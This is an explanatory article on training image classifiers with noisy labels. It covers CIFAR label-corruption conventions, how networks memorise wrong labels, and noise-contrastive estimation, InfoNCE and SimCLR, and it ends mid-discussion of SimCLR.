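# Training image classifiers on noisy labels with meta-alignment and noise-contrastive estimation

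## What is label noise, and how is it imposed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100?

Label noise is the presence of wrong class labels in a classifier's training data, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". An image's true class is its clean label. The class recorded in the dataset is its noisy label, even when that record is correct. The noise rate is the share of training images whose recorded label is wrong. Researchers usually test defences against label noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two public collections of small photographs, after deliberately corrupting the labels.

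### How a classifier uses a label

A neural network for image classification passes an image through a stack of layers. The vector that enters the last layer is called the image's representation, or its features. The last layer turns the features into one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as an approximation of the posterior, the probability of each class given the image.

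Training usually compares the network's output with the recorded label using cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that label. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.05, the loss is about 0.36 when the label is "cat" and about 3.0 when it is "dog". Each gradient step averages the loss over a small random batch of images and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

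The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives this step for a corrupted dataset. The only change is that the noisy label replaces the true one, so the network learns from wrong labels as if they were correct. Suppose the picture in the second example shows a cat but is labelled "dog". The network correctly predicted "cat", but the loss is still large, and the update raises the probability of "dog". Over many passes, a large network can memorise such labels.

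### Where wrong labels come from

Having experts label millions of images is too expensive, so dataset builders use substitutes. Patrini and colleagues name the two most popular: paying non-experts on crowdsourcing platforms, and using an image search keyword as the label for every result. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, also list measurement errors and labellers' personal biases as sources of label noise. Some images, such as medical ones, are hard to label even for careful people. Song and colleagues cite reported noise rates between 8.0% and 38.5% for real datasets.

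*Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, by Xiao, Xia and colleagues, shows how a high noise rate arises in a clothing dataset. They gathered a million product photographs from shopping websites and took the labels from the sellers' text, keeping an image only if the text contained the keywords of exactly one of 14 classes. When they checked a portion by hand, 61.54% of the labels were right. They sorted the errors into "confusing" noise, which is a reasonable mistake such as knitwear filed as a sweater, and "pure random" noise, which is a label unrelated to the picture, often because the text belonged to something else.

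*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls label noise closed-set when every mislabelled image still belongs to one of the classes in the dataset. In open-set noise, a mislabelled image may belong to none of them, as when a search for "jaguar" returns a car and the classes are all animals. Corrupted CIFAR labels are normally closed-set, which makes the problem simpler than with web-crawled images because the correct label is always one of the dataset's classes.

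### The transition matrix and the types of noise

The standard description of label noise is a transition matrix T, with one row for each true class and one column for each recorded class. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an image of true class i is labelled j, so every row sums to one. For a perfectly labelled dataset, T has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly across the other classes. With noise rate r and c classes, each diagonal entry of the transition matrix is 1 − r and every other entry is r/(c − 1).

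Asymmetric noise mislabels some images of one class as a particular similar class, so a truck may be labeled an automobile but never a frog. Patrini et al. and Ghosh et al. use the term more broadly, for any noise whose probabilities depend only on the true class, but in CIFAR experiments it nearly always has the narrower meaning. Song et al. also define pair noise, a strict version in which all mislabeled images from a class get the same wrong label.

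No single matrix of error rates can describe instance-dependent noise, because the chance of an error varies from picture to picture within a class. Xiao and colleagues found this in their clothing data, where mislabelled hoodies tended to look alike. Their model estimated a 91% chance of a correct label for one easily recognised T-shirt and a 24% chance for one that resembled chiffon. On the clothing images, this picture-dependent model reached 78.24% accuracy, against 76.22% for an earlier method that used one matrix for all images. On CIFAR-10, with artificial errors that depended only on the class, the two methods reached 66.76% and 66.66% at 40% noise.

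### The CIFAR images and their artificial errors

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes both collections, which he made with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton from a larger set of 80 million tiny web images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but a hundred classes, so each class has only 500 training images and 100 test images. Its classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The aquatic mammals superclass, for example, contains beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale.

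The labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were originally noisy, because each picture was labeled with the search term that had found it. Paid students then removed the pictures that did not fit. Because the remaining labels are fairly clean, an experimenter can treat them as correct, corrupt the training labels by a known rule, leave the test labels unchanged, and measure how much accuracy a method preserves.

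Asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 usually follows the scheme of Patrini and colleagues. It changes some truck labels to automobile, some bird labels to airplane and some deer labels to horse, and it changes some cat labels to dog and some dog labels to cat. The other five classes keep their labels. On CIFAR-100, some labels in each class change to the next class in the same superclass, and those in the last class change to the first.

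The same nominal rate therefore gives different true noise rates on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, "40% asymmetric noise" mislabels 2,000 images in each of five classes, so 10,000 of the 50,000 labels are wrong and the true noise rate is 20%. The classes also change size. The label "automobile" covers 7,000 images, 2,000 of them trucks, while the label "truck" covers 3,000 images, all of them trucks. On CIFAR-100, the noise mislabels images in every class, so the true rate is 40%.

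Current papers still use these methods. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) tests each dataset with symmetric noise at 20%, 50% and 80%, and with pair noise and instance-dependent noise, each at 40%. It also uses versions of CIFAR that contain human labelling errors and have noise rates from 9.0% to 40.2%.

### What "40% symmetric noise" means

Flipping 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, each to one of the nine wrong classes, leaves about 3,000 of the 5,000 cats correctly labelled and spreads the other 2,000 across the other classes, about 222 to each. The same happens to every other class, so the 5,000 images labelled "cat" then consist of about 3,000 cats and about 222 images from each of the nine other classes.

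Some researchers instead pick 40% of the images and draw a new label for each from all ten classes, including the true one. About one draw in ten restores the correct label, so the real noise rate is 36%. Of the images then labelled "cat", about 3,200 are cats and about 200 come from each other class. *NLNL* (2019), a paper on training networks with labels that an image does not have, calls this convention *symm-inc* and the one that excludes the true label *symm-exc*. Its *symm-inc* experiments with nominal rates of 10%, 30% and 50% have real rates of 9%, 27% and 45%. With c classes, the real rate under *symm-inc* is the stated rate times (c − 1)/c. The difference is small on CIFAR-100, where 40% becomes 39.6%.

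| Stated rate, CIFAR-10 | Cats among 5,000 "cat" labels, true class excluded | From each other class | Cats, true class included | From each other class | Real rate, true class included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,000 | 111 | 4,100 | 100 | 18% |
| 40% | 3,000 | 222 | 3,200 | 200 | 36% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 278 | 2,750 | 250 | 45% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 444 | 1,400 | 400 | 72% |
| 90% | 500 | 500 | 950 | 450 | 81% |

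With 90% noise on ten classes, as in the last row, the labels carry no information if the true class is excluded, because each label then has 500 images of every class. If the true class is included, cats still outnumber any other class under "cat" by about two to one. *DivideMix* (2020), a widely used method that separates probably clean from probably wrong labels, reached 76.0% test accuracy at its best point in training on CIFAR-10 with "90%" noise. This was possible only because its main experiments follow the inclusive convention.

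This problem also affects comparisons between papers. Fan and Li copy the scores of rival methods from the papers that first published them, and their DivideMix row repeats the DivideMix paper's results, which use the inclusive convention. A reader would have to check the source of every other row to be sure that "80%" means the same corruption throughout.

### Why learning remains possible

Even at a high noise rate, the correct label can be the most common one. Under symmetric noise with the true class excluded, an image keeps its true label with probability 1 − r and receives any given wrong label with probability r/(c − 1). The true label is the likeliest as long as

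1 − r > r/(c − 1), which is the same as r < (c − 1)/c.

The limit is 90% for ten classes and 99% for a hundred. At 80% noise on CIFAR-100, each label is given on average to about 100 images that belong to its class and only about four from each of the other 99 classes.

Pictures that are themselves ambiguous pass the same test. Write p(j) for the clean posterior, the probability that the image truly belongs to class j. Multiplying by the transition matrix gives the noisy posterior, the probability that the recorded label is j:

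noisy p(j) = r/(c − 1) + [1 − rc/(c − 1)] × p(j).

Symmetric label noise multiplies every class's clean probability by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the order of the classes stays the same as long as the factor is positive. For example, if a blurry picture is a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, then at 40% noise on CIFAR-10 the recorded label is "cat" with probability 0.38 and "dog" with probability 0.27. At 80% noise, these probabilities fall to 0.156 and 0.133. "Cat" is still the more likely label, but the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about two, and a network needs many more examples to detect it.

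Ghosh and colleagues prove a matching result about training. They consider losses whose sum over all possible labels is constant, a property that mean absolute error has and cross-entropy lacks. For such a loss, the classifier that minimises the average loss on clean labels also minimises it on symmetrically noisy ones, provided that the noise rate is below (c − 1)/c. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (2023), like other theoretical work, also assumes this condition, under which the true label remains the dominant one. These results don't guarantee success with the 5,000 training images per class in CIFAR-10, let alone the 500 in CIFAR-100. Patrini and colleagues likewise note that flexible models can in principle withstand almost any level of symmetric noise, but only with enough samples.

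Asymmetric noise has a much lower limit. At 50% noise, a truck is as likely to be labeled "automobile" as "truck", and above that the wrong label is more likely, so *DivideMix* stops at 40%. Patrini and colleagues went to 60%, and the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a 14-layer network trained with plain cross-entropy fell from 87.8% to 57.6%. A classifier that had learned the noisy posterior perfectly would misclassify all five classes whose labels are flipped and score about 50%, so the network had come close to learning that posterior.

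### The two families of methods

Contrastive methods reduce the classifier's dependence on labels by training a network, without labels, to give similar features to two altered views of one image and different features to different images. Their mathematics comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a model by training it to tell real data from samples of a known "noise" distribution. This noise is used deliberately and is unrelated to label noise. Methods based on meta-learning keep the labels but check them against a trusted signal, usually a small "clean set" of images with verified labels. They estimate how a training step on each example would affect the loss on the clean set, and raise or lower the example's weight accordingly. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, call the opening stage of this process an alignment phase, because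 examples that agree with the clean set gain weight while conflicting ones lose it. Building on that idea, "meta-alignment" is a working term, not an established method's name, for using meta-learning to keep the training signal in agreement with a trusted signal, by either reweighting examples or correcting their labels.

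## How do wrong labels damage a classifier during training?

Wrong labels do most of their damage late in training. A large network first learns what the images of each class have in common, and at this stage it often classifies mislabelled images correctly. Later it also fits the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images falls. Both stages result from how much influence cross-entropy gives each training image.

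### How hard each image pulls

Write h for an image's features and q(c) for the probability that the network gives to class c. The last layer holds a vector of weights for each class and multiplies it by h to get that class's score. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class c is

(q(c) − y(c)) × h,

where y(c) is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other class. A training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. This raises the recorded class's score for images with similar features and lowers the other scores. The further the prediction is from the label, the larger the step. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, show that in the earlier layers, too, label noise affects the gradient only through the difference q − y.

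In the earlier example, the network gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog". If the label is "cat", the factor for the cat weights is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. If the label is "dog", the factor for the dog weights is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, and the factor for the cat weights is +0.7, which pushes the correct score down. If the network improves until it gives every cat picture a probability of 0.99 for "cat", a correctly labelled cat has a factor of −0.01, but a mislabelled one still has a factor of almost −1 for its wrong class, so it pulls on the weights about as hard as a hundred correctly labelled cats.

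The network learns the correct pattern first because the correct labels in a class together push harder than the wrong ones. Under 40% symmetric noise, CIFAR-10 has 3,000 correctly labelled cats and about 222 with each wrong label. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.1. If all cats had the same features, the correct labels would push the "cat" score up with a total force of 3,000 × 0.9 = 2,700, and the wrong ones would push it down with 2,000 × 0.1 = 200. For the "dog" score, the 222 cats labelled "dog" would push up with a force of about 200, and the other cats would push down with about 478. So the network learns to classify cats correctly. Once it gives every cat a "cat" probability of 0.99, the correct labels push the "cat" score up with a force of only 30, while the wrong ones push it down with 1,980.

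If cats shared the same features, this reversal would do little harm. The two forces would balance at a probability of 0.6, the noisy posterior, since 3,000 × 0.4 = 2,000 × 0.6. The network would be less confident but would still classify every cat correctly.

Real pictures differ, however, and a large network can find details that set one mislabelled cat apart from the others. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives lighting artefacts and sensor noise as examples. The network can then memorise the wrong label by raising the "dog" score for those details alone, which has little effect on its predictions for other images. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures memorisation as the dependence between predictions and recorded labels among images of the same true class.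 A network that had learned only what cats look like would show no such dependence, because its predictions for cats would not vary with their recorded labels.

### Networks can fit any labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that image classifiers can memorise random labels. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained five networks without changing the training settings. Each network fitted at least 99.3% of the random labels, but its test accuracy was between 9.8% and 10.6%, about what guessing would give. The same five networks reached test accuracies of 50.5% to 85.8% when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

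The networks took only modestly longer to fit random labels than true ones. They fitted images of random pixels faster than randomly labelled photographs, probably because random-pixel images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object. Random labels on photographs are harder to fit because similar pictures carry conflicting labels.

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 that comes to 103,072 weights, and the smallest of the paper's five networks had 1.2 million.

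Networks trained on partly randomised labels still fitted the whole training set, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching 90%. A network can therefore learn from the correct labels and memorise the wrong ones in the same run.

### The common pattern comes first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether networks learn real data and random data in the same way. They trained a small network for one epoch (one pass through the data) 100 times, each from different starting weights. On real data, the network classified many images correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. On random data, the images differed much less in difficulty.

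They then replaced 20% to 80% of the training labels with random ones, both on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. Meanwhile, the learned boundaries between classes grew more intricate. To measure this, they counted the images whose predicted class flips under a change too small to see. The count rose greatly as the network moved from learning real patterns to fitting noise.

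Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that regularisers, which are meant to discourage overfitting, were neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new images. Most of their networks fitted random labels even with a regulariser switched on. Arpit and colleagues found that regularisers do slow memorisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, worked best, reducing the fit to random labels without lowering accuracy on real data. Both findings can be true, because a regulariser may slow the fitting of wrong labels without preventing it.

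Liu and colleagues tracked correctly and wrongly labelled images separately while training a ResNet-34, a widely used 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Later, it predicted their wrong labels instead.

They also proved that this sequence does not require a deep network. Their model is a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points, some with random labels, in a space with nearly as many dimensions as there are training points. Early on, the factors q − y have similar sizes, so all points influence the gradient about equally. Since most labels are correct, the gradient moves the classifier towards the true boundary. The factors then shrink for correctly labelled points and grow for mislabelled ones, and the gradient turns towards directions unrelated to the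 true boundary. The space has enough of these directions for the classifier to fit every wrong label. The theorem covers only this idealised setting, with tight clouds and very large samples. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) found a similar two-stage course in a two-layer convolutional network trained on 100 synthetic examples, each with a 10% chance of a flipped label.

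Liu and colleagues then tested the explanation by adding a term to the loss that rewards agreement with the network's earlier predictions. This changes the factor q − y in the gradient to q − y + λg, where λ sets the term's strength and g is the correction it supplies. The correction keeps the gradient from shrinking for correctly labelled images and cancels most of the wrong label's effect for mislabelled ones. The same network then did not memorise the wrong labels and kept learning from the correct ones.

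### When a single image is memorised

Images differ widely in when the network learns their recorded labels. In *Consistency Aware Robust Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sarfraz, Zonooz and Arani (2025) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise and checked after every epoch whether its prediction for each image matched the recorded label. Over the first 50 epochs, the predictions almost always matched for correctly labelled images and almost never for mislabelled ones. By epoch 300, the prediction for the median mislabelled image had matched its wrong label in half of the epochs, so the network had typically adopted the wrong label around the middle of training.

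The network fits wrong labels earlier when they name a class that resembles the true one. At the end of training, the average match rate for each pair of true class and wrong label ranged from 0.56 to 0.70, and it was highest for cats labeled as dogs and dogs labeled as cats. This is probably because the network already gives a cat some probability of being a dog, so it needs to change less to fit that error. The spread is small, but it suggests that asymmetric noise shortens the period in which the network's predictions are more accurate than the labels.

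Li and colleagues found that, in medical images, entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, fell steadily for correctly labelled images and stayed high for mislabelled ones. Their model's predictions for mislabelled images mostly continued to contradict the labels throughout training, whereas the CIFAR-10 network ended up agreeing with its wrong labels. The difference may arise because Li and colleagues used CLIP, a type of model designed to match images with text, which has usually been trained extensively beforehand.

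They also found that a mislabelled mole and a correctly labelled but difficult one could have almost identical entropy curves. A network's uncertainty about an image is therefore weak evidence that the label is wrong, which matters for methods that select images by their loss.

### How much accuracy is lost

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues report results for a ResNet-34 trained with standard cross-entropy, but give no accuracy for the same network trained on clean labels. The nearest comparison comes from Fan and Li (2026), who trained the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with both clean and noisy labels in *Leveraging Dissimilarity Invariance as a Robust Anchor for Learning with Noisy Labels*. The figures below are test accuracies in per cent.

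| Network and dataset | Clean labels | 20% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.7 | 87.3 | 80.0 | 56.9 | – |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | – | 87.0 | 78.2 | – | 85.0 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | – | 58.7 | 42.5 | – | 42.7 |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 perform almost alike on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise and differ by about two points at 50%, so 95.7% is a reasonable stand-in for ResNet-34's missing clean-label accuracy. By that estimate, noise lowers ResNet-34's accuracy by about 9 points at 20% and 17 or 18 points at 50%. The drop is smaller than the noise rate because the network still learns from the correctly labeled majority. But ResNet-18 makes three times as many errors at 20% noise as with clean labels, and ten times as many at 80%.

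In the same paper, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues reweighted the CIFAR-100 training images with the help of 2,000 trusted labels, and their ResNet-34 reached 73.6% accuracy at 20% noise. It should do at least as well with entirely clean labels, so wrong labels lower the accuracy of standard training by at least 15 points at 20% noise and 31 points at 50%. At 50% noise, only about 250 images in each class have the correct label.

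Asymmetric noise does more harm per wrong label than symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10, asymmetric noise at a nominal 40% rate corrupts only 20% of all labels, yet the ResNet-34 scored two points lower than with 20% symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100, where the same setting corrupts 40% of labels, the network scored about as low as with 50% symmetric noise.

The evidence is mixed on whether human labeling errors do more damage than artificial noise. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to relabel the CIFAR training images, and their paper, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, reports that human errors pose difficulties that artificial noise does not. But in Fan and Li's ResNet-18 experiments, plain training on the noisiest version of these labels, with 40% errors, reached 83.3% accuracy. That is about what one would expect at the same error rate, given the results with 20% and 50% symmetric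 noise.

### Features or final layer

A network that gives wrong answers may have poor features, or it may have good features and a final layer that misuses them, in which case retraining that layer would be enough to repair it. Researchers have not settled which explanation is more accurate. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, infers that memorisation takes place in the last few layers. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) finds no consensus. Some studies it covers point to the last layers, others point to neurons throughout the network, and one attributes the problem to the features rather than the classifier.

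Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared features directly. They trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, ten at each setting, and checked whether two networks agree about which images are alike. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour in the first network's features and looked up how near that neighbour is in the second network's. The score is

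Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A),

where N is the number of images. It is close to 0 if the neighbours agree and close to 1 if the two sets of features are unrelated. In very wide networks, the hidden features learned with moderate label noise were almost equivalent to those learned with clean labels. The class scores that enter the softmax were not: with noisy labels, they differed even between two networks trained on exactly the same data. This places most of the harm in the last step, at least for wide networks. In narrow networks, noisy labels actually gave more informative features than clean ones.

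Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion with probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the output of one layer. Their probe finds the main directions in which each class's training images vary and assigns a new image to the class whose directions fit it best. They fitted the probe with the same corrupted labels they used to train the network. When they redrew 80% of the MNIST training labels at random, which made about 72% of all the training labels wrong, the network scored 34% on the test images and a probe on one of its later layers scored over 80%.

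For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best probe was no better than the network at 20% label corruption, but it was 20%, 67% and 119% better at 40%, 60% and 80%. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain on an accuracy of 50% would be ten points. The best layer was chosen by its test accuracy, which inflates the probe's score. The networks were also trained without dropout or batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step, so their baseline scores are low. The probes show that useful information survives in the features, but they overstate how much accuracy a practitioner could recover.

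Entirely random labels can harm the features a network learns. Umar and colleagues found that these features were worse than those of a network with random weights. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained a network on MNIST with random labels, and a probe given the true labels could still recover the correct digit from it with 95% accuracy. The same procedure reached only 4% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels before learning a real task can help or hurt, and traced the harm to later layers that had become too specialised.

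The clearest evidence that ordinary label noise damages features comes from Fan and Li's ResNet-18 experiments. They measured the cosine similarity between the features of two images, which is 1 when the feature vectors point the same way. They used a tree of class names to determine which classes are related, such as horse and dog, and which are not, such as automobile and frog.

| Training labels | Same class | Related classes | Unrelated classes |
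|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 20% symmetric | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 50% symmetric | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 80% symmetric | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 40% human errors | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

As label noise increases, the network's features become less similar for images of the same class and more similar for images of related classes, while the similarity between unrelated classes hardly changes. At 80% noise, two images from the same class are barely more alike than two from related classes. Human errors blur related classes most of all, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that people confuse trucks and automobiles far more often than most other classes. More blurring does not always mean more errors, though. The gap in similarity between same-class and related-class pairs is 0.09 with human errors and 0.19 at 50% symmetric noise, yet the network trained on human labels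 is more accurate.

Fan and Li use an approximation to explain why the similarity between unrelated images stays stable. One training step changes the similarity of two images roughly in proportion to the overlap between their predicted class probabilities, so it changes most for pairs that the network partly confuses. The derivation drops a term because it is usually small, but that term is large when a cat is wrongly labeled "frog" and the other image really is a frog. This is the case where one would expect a wrong label to pull unrelated images together. Fan and Li's measurements include such pairs, and similarity still changed less for unrelated pairs than for related ones, so the measurements support the claim better than the derivation does.

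Fan and Li's earlier paper, *Combating Semantic Contamination in Learning with Label Noise* (2025), describes a worse distortion, "semantic contamination", in which a network trained on noisy labels comes to treat a cat as more like an airplane than like a dog. The evidence comes from a method that replaces suspect labels with the predictions of two networks. Errors in those predictions can feed back into training, so the evidence does not show that plain training has the same effect. In the ResNet-18 averages above, related classes remain more similar than unrelated ones at every noise level, although the averages could hide a few exceptions.

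The studies that found intact features also measured different things from those that found damaged ones. Umar and colleagues looked at nearest neighbours in very wide networks under moderate noise, while Fan and Li looked at average similarities in a standard ResNet-18 with up to 80% noise. An image's nearest neighbour can stay the same while its whole class spreads out. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested the final layer most directly, using a probe that kept the features and refit only the classifier with true labels. Its accuracy was sometimes fairly close to that of a network trained entirely on clean labels, which suggests that much of the damage can be reversed with true labels. Without true labels, the new classifier has to learn from the same wrong labels as the old one.

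## What is noise-contrastive estimation, and what does it learn from wrong labels?

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) fits a probability model to data by training a classifier to tell the data from samples of a known distribution. Its inventors designed it for models whose probabilities are hard to scale to sum to one. Researchers later turned it into contrastive losses, and some have applied it directly to class labels, where it estimates how likely each recorded label is for a given image. If some of the recorded labels are wrong, the estimate reproduces the errors.

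### Estimating a density by classification

Many image models give only relative probabilities. They can tell us that one picture is five times as likely as another, but not how likely either of them is. That would require dividing by a total over all possible pictures, the normalising constant, which usually takes too much computation. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, avoid computing this total. They draw artificial samples, which they call noise or reference data, from a known distribution and train a classifier to separate them from the real data.

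Let p(u) be the unknown density of the data, n(u) the known density of the reference samples, and ν the number of reference samples per data point. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point u from the mixture is real data is

P(data | u) = p(u) / (p(u) + ν n(u)).

The odds, P(data | u) divided by P(reference | u), are therefore p(u) / (ν n(u)). Since ν and n(u) are known, we can compute p(u) from the odds. For example, suppose there is one reference sample per data point, and a well-trained classifier gives a point u a 0.8 probability of being data. The odds are 4 to 1, so if the reference density at u is 0.1, the data density is 0.4.

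To fit a model this way, one writes its log-density as g(u) + c, where g is the unscaled part and c is one extra number that stands in for the normalising constant. The classifier's log-odds are then g(u) + c − ln n(u) − ln ν, and ordinary cross-entropy training adjusts g and c together. At each point u the expected loss is proportional to

−p(u) ln h − ν n(u) ln(1 − h),

where h is the classifier's probability of "data". This is smallest when h equals p(u) / (p(u) + ν n(u)), which happens only when g(u) + c equals ln p(u). The best model therefore has the right scale, although nothing in the training forces it to integrate to one. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model, can't treat c as a free number, because raising c raises the likelihood of every data point without limit. In NCE, a higher c also makes the classifier mistake reference samples for data, and the loss goes up.

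The longer version of the paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), also explains how to choose the reference distribution. It must produce samples wherever the data can occur, because the classifier learns nothing about regions without them. It should also resemble the data, because a classifier that can easily separate the two need not learn much about the data's structure. If the reference distribution matches the data exactly and the model is already normalised, the expected squared error is twice the theoretical minimum with one reference sample per data point and 1.1 times with ten. With very many reference samples, the choice of distribution has little effect.

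### InfoNCE

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, changed the task from a yes-or-no question to a multiple choice. They trained networks to predict later parts of a signal, such as a speech recording, from a summary c of the earlier parts. The network sees N candidates. One, the positive, is the true continuation, and the other N − 1, the negatives, come from the data at large. A score function f(x, c) rates how well each candidate fits, and the loss, which they named InfoNCE, is the cross-entropy of picking the positive:

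L = −ln [ f(x₊, c) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, c) ],

where x₊ is the positive and the sum runs over all N candidates.

The best score function follows from Bayes' rule again. If candidate i is the positive, it came from p(x | c) and all the others came from p(x). Multiplying these densities together, and dividing by the product of p(x) over all the candidates, gives

P(i is the positive) = [p(xᵢ | c) / p(xᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(xⱼ | c) / p(xⱼ)].

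This has the same form as the fraction in the loss, so the best f(x, c) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), which measures how much more likely the candidate becomes once the context is known. The number of negatives doesn't affect this result.

Unlike the original NCE, InfoNCE doesn't recover the scale. Doubling every score leaves the fraction unchanged, and the scaling factor may even differ between contexts. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that the learned scores therefore can't be used directly as density ratios. The missing scale doesn't matter for a network that only has to rank candidates.

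InfoNCE also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between c and x, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is the average of ln [p(x | c) / p(x)], and the bound is ln N minus the average loss. The loss can't fall below zero, so the bound never exceeds ln N, which is about 1.1 with three candidates and 9.0 with 8,192.

### Temperature and negatives

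For images, the score is usually exp(s/τ), where s is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors and the temperature τ is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. For example, if the similarity is 0.9 to the positive and 0.1 and 0.2 to two negatives, and τ is 0.5, the three scores are exp(1.8) = 6.05, exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(0.4) = 1.49. They add up to 8.76, so the positive gets a probability of 6.05/8.76 = 0.69 and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37.

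*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) derives how hard the loss pushes on each similarity. It pushes each negative's similarity down with a strength equal to that negative's probability divided by the temperature τ, and it pushes the positive's similarity up with the sum of those strengths. In the example, the negatives have probabilities of 0.14 and 0.17, so their pushes are 0.28 and 0.34, and the positive's is 0.62. At a lower temperature, a larger share of the push on the negatives goes to the closest one.

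The table shows this example alongside results from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), who trained a network on ImageNet at four temperatures in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that they then trained on the network's features with true labels.

| Temperature | Example: loss | Example: share of the push on the closer negative | ImageNet: positive picked correctly | ImageNet: classification accuracy |
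|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 88% | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 73% | 87.8% | 64.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 55% | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 52% | 59.1% | 58.0% |

The network was best at finding the positive at a temperature of 0.05, but its features were most useful at 0.1. Wang and Liu attribute this to the fact that the negatives closest to an image often show the same kind of object. Suppose a cat picture has two negatives, another cat at similarity 0.8 and a frog at 0.1. The other cat receives 80% of the push at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.1, so at the lower temperature training pushes the two cats apart and has almost no effect on the frog. On CIFAR-10, their features spread out evenly at a temperature of 0.07 and formed clusters at 0.2. When only the closest negative counted, the model learned nothing useful, and when all negatives counted equally, it did clearly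 worse than with the ordinary loss.

More negatives make the task harder and tighten the bound on mutual information. Chen and colleagues found that large batches, which supply more negatives, helped considerably in 100-epoch training runs. The advantage shrank or vanished in longer runs, where each image is compared with many different negatives anyway.

### SimCLR and SupCon

SimCLR, a method by Chen and colleagues, makes two views of every image in a batch by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. The two views of one image form the positive pair, and the 2(N − 1) views of the other images in a batch of N are the negatives. Without the colour changes, the network could match two crops by their colours alone. A small network called the projection head turns the features into the vectors used in the loss, and is discarded after training. The features gave an accuracy more than ten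 points higher than the head's output, because the loss removes information about whatever the alterations change. A classifier using the features identified how far an image had been rotated with 67.6% accuracy, compared with 25.6% using the head's output and 25% by guessing.

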